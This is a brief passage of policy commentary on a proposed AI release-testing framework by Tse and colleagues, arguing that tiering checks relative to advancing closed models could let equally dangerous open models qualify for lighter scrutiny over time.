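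Yet the framework could still let the marginal-risk problem return. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the best closed ones. Closed models keep improving, so a model that needs thorough testing today could qualify for light checks a year later without becoming any less dangerous. The red lines and periodic reviews should limit this, but only if a developer that withholds a release can expect its rivals to do the same.
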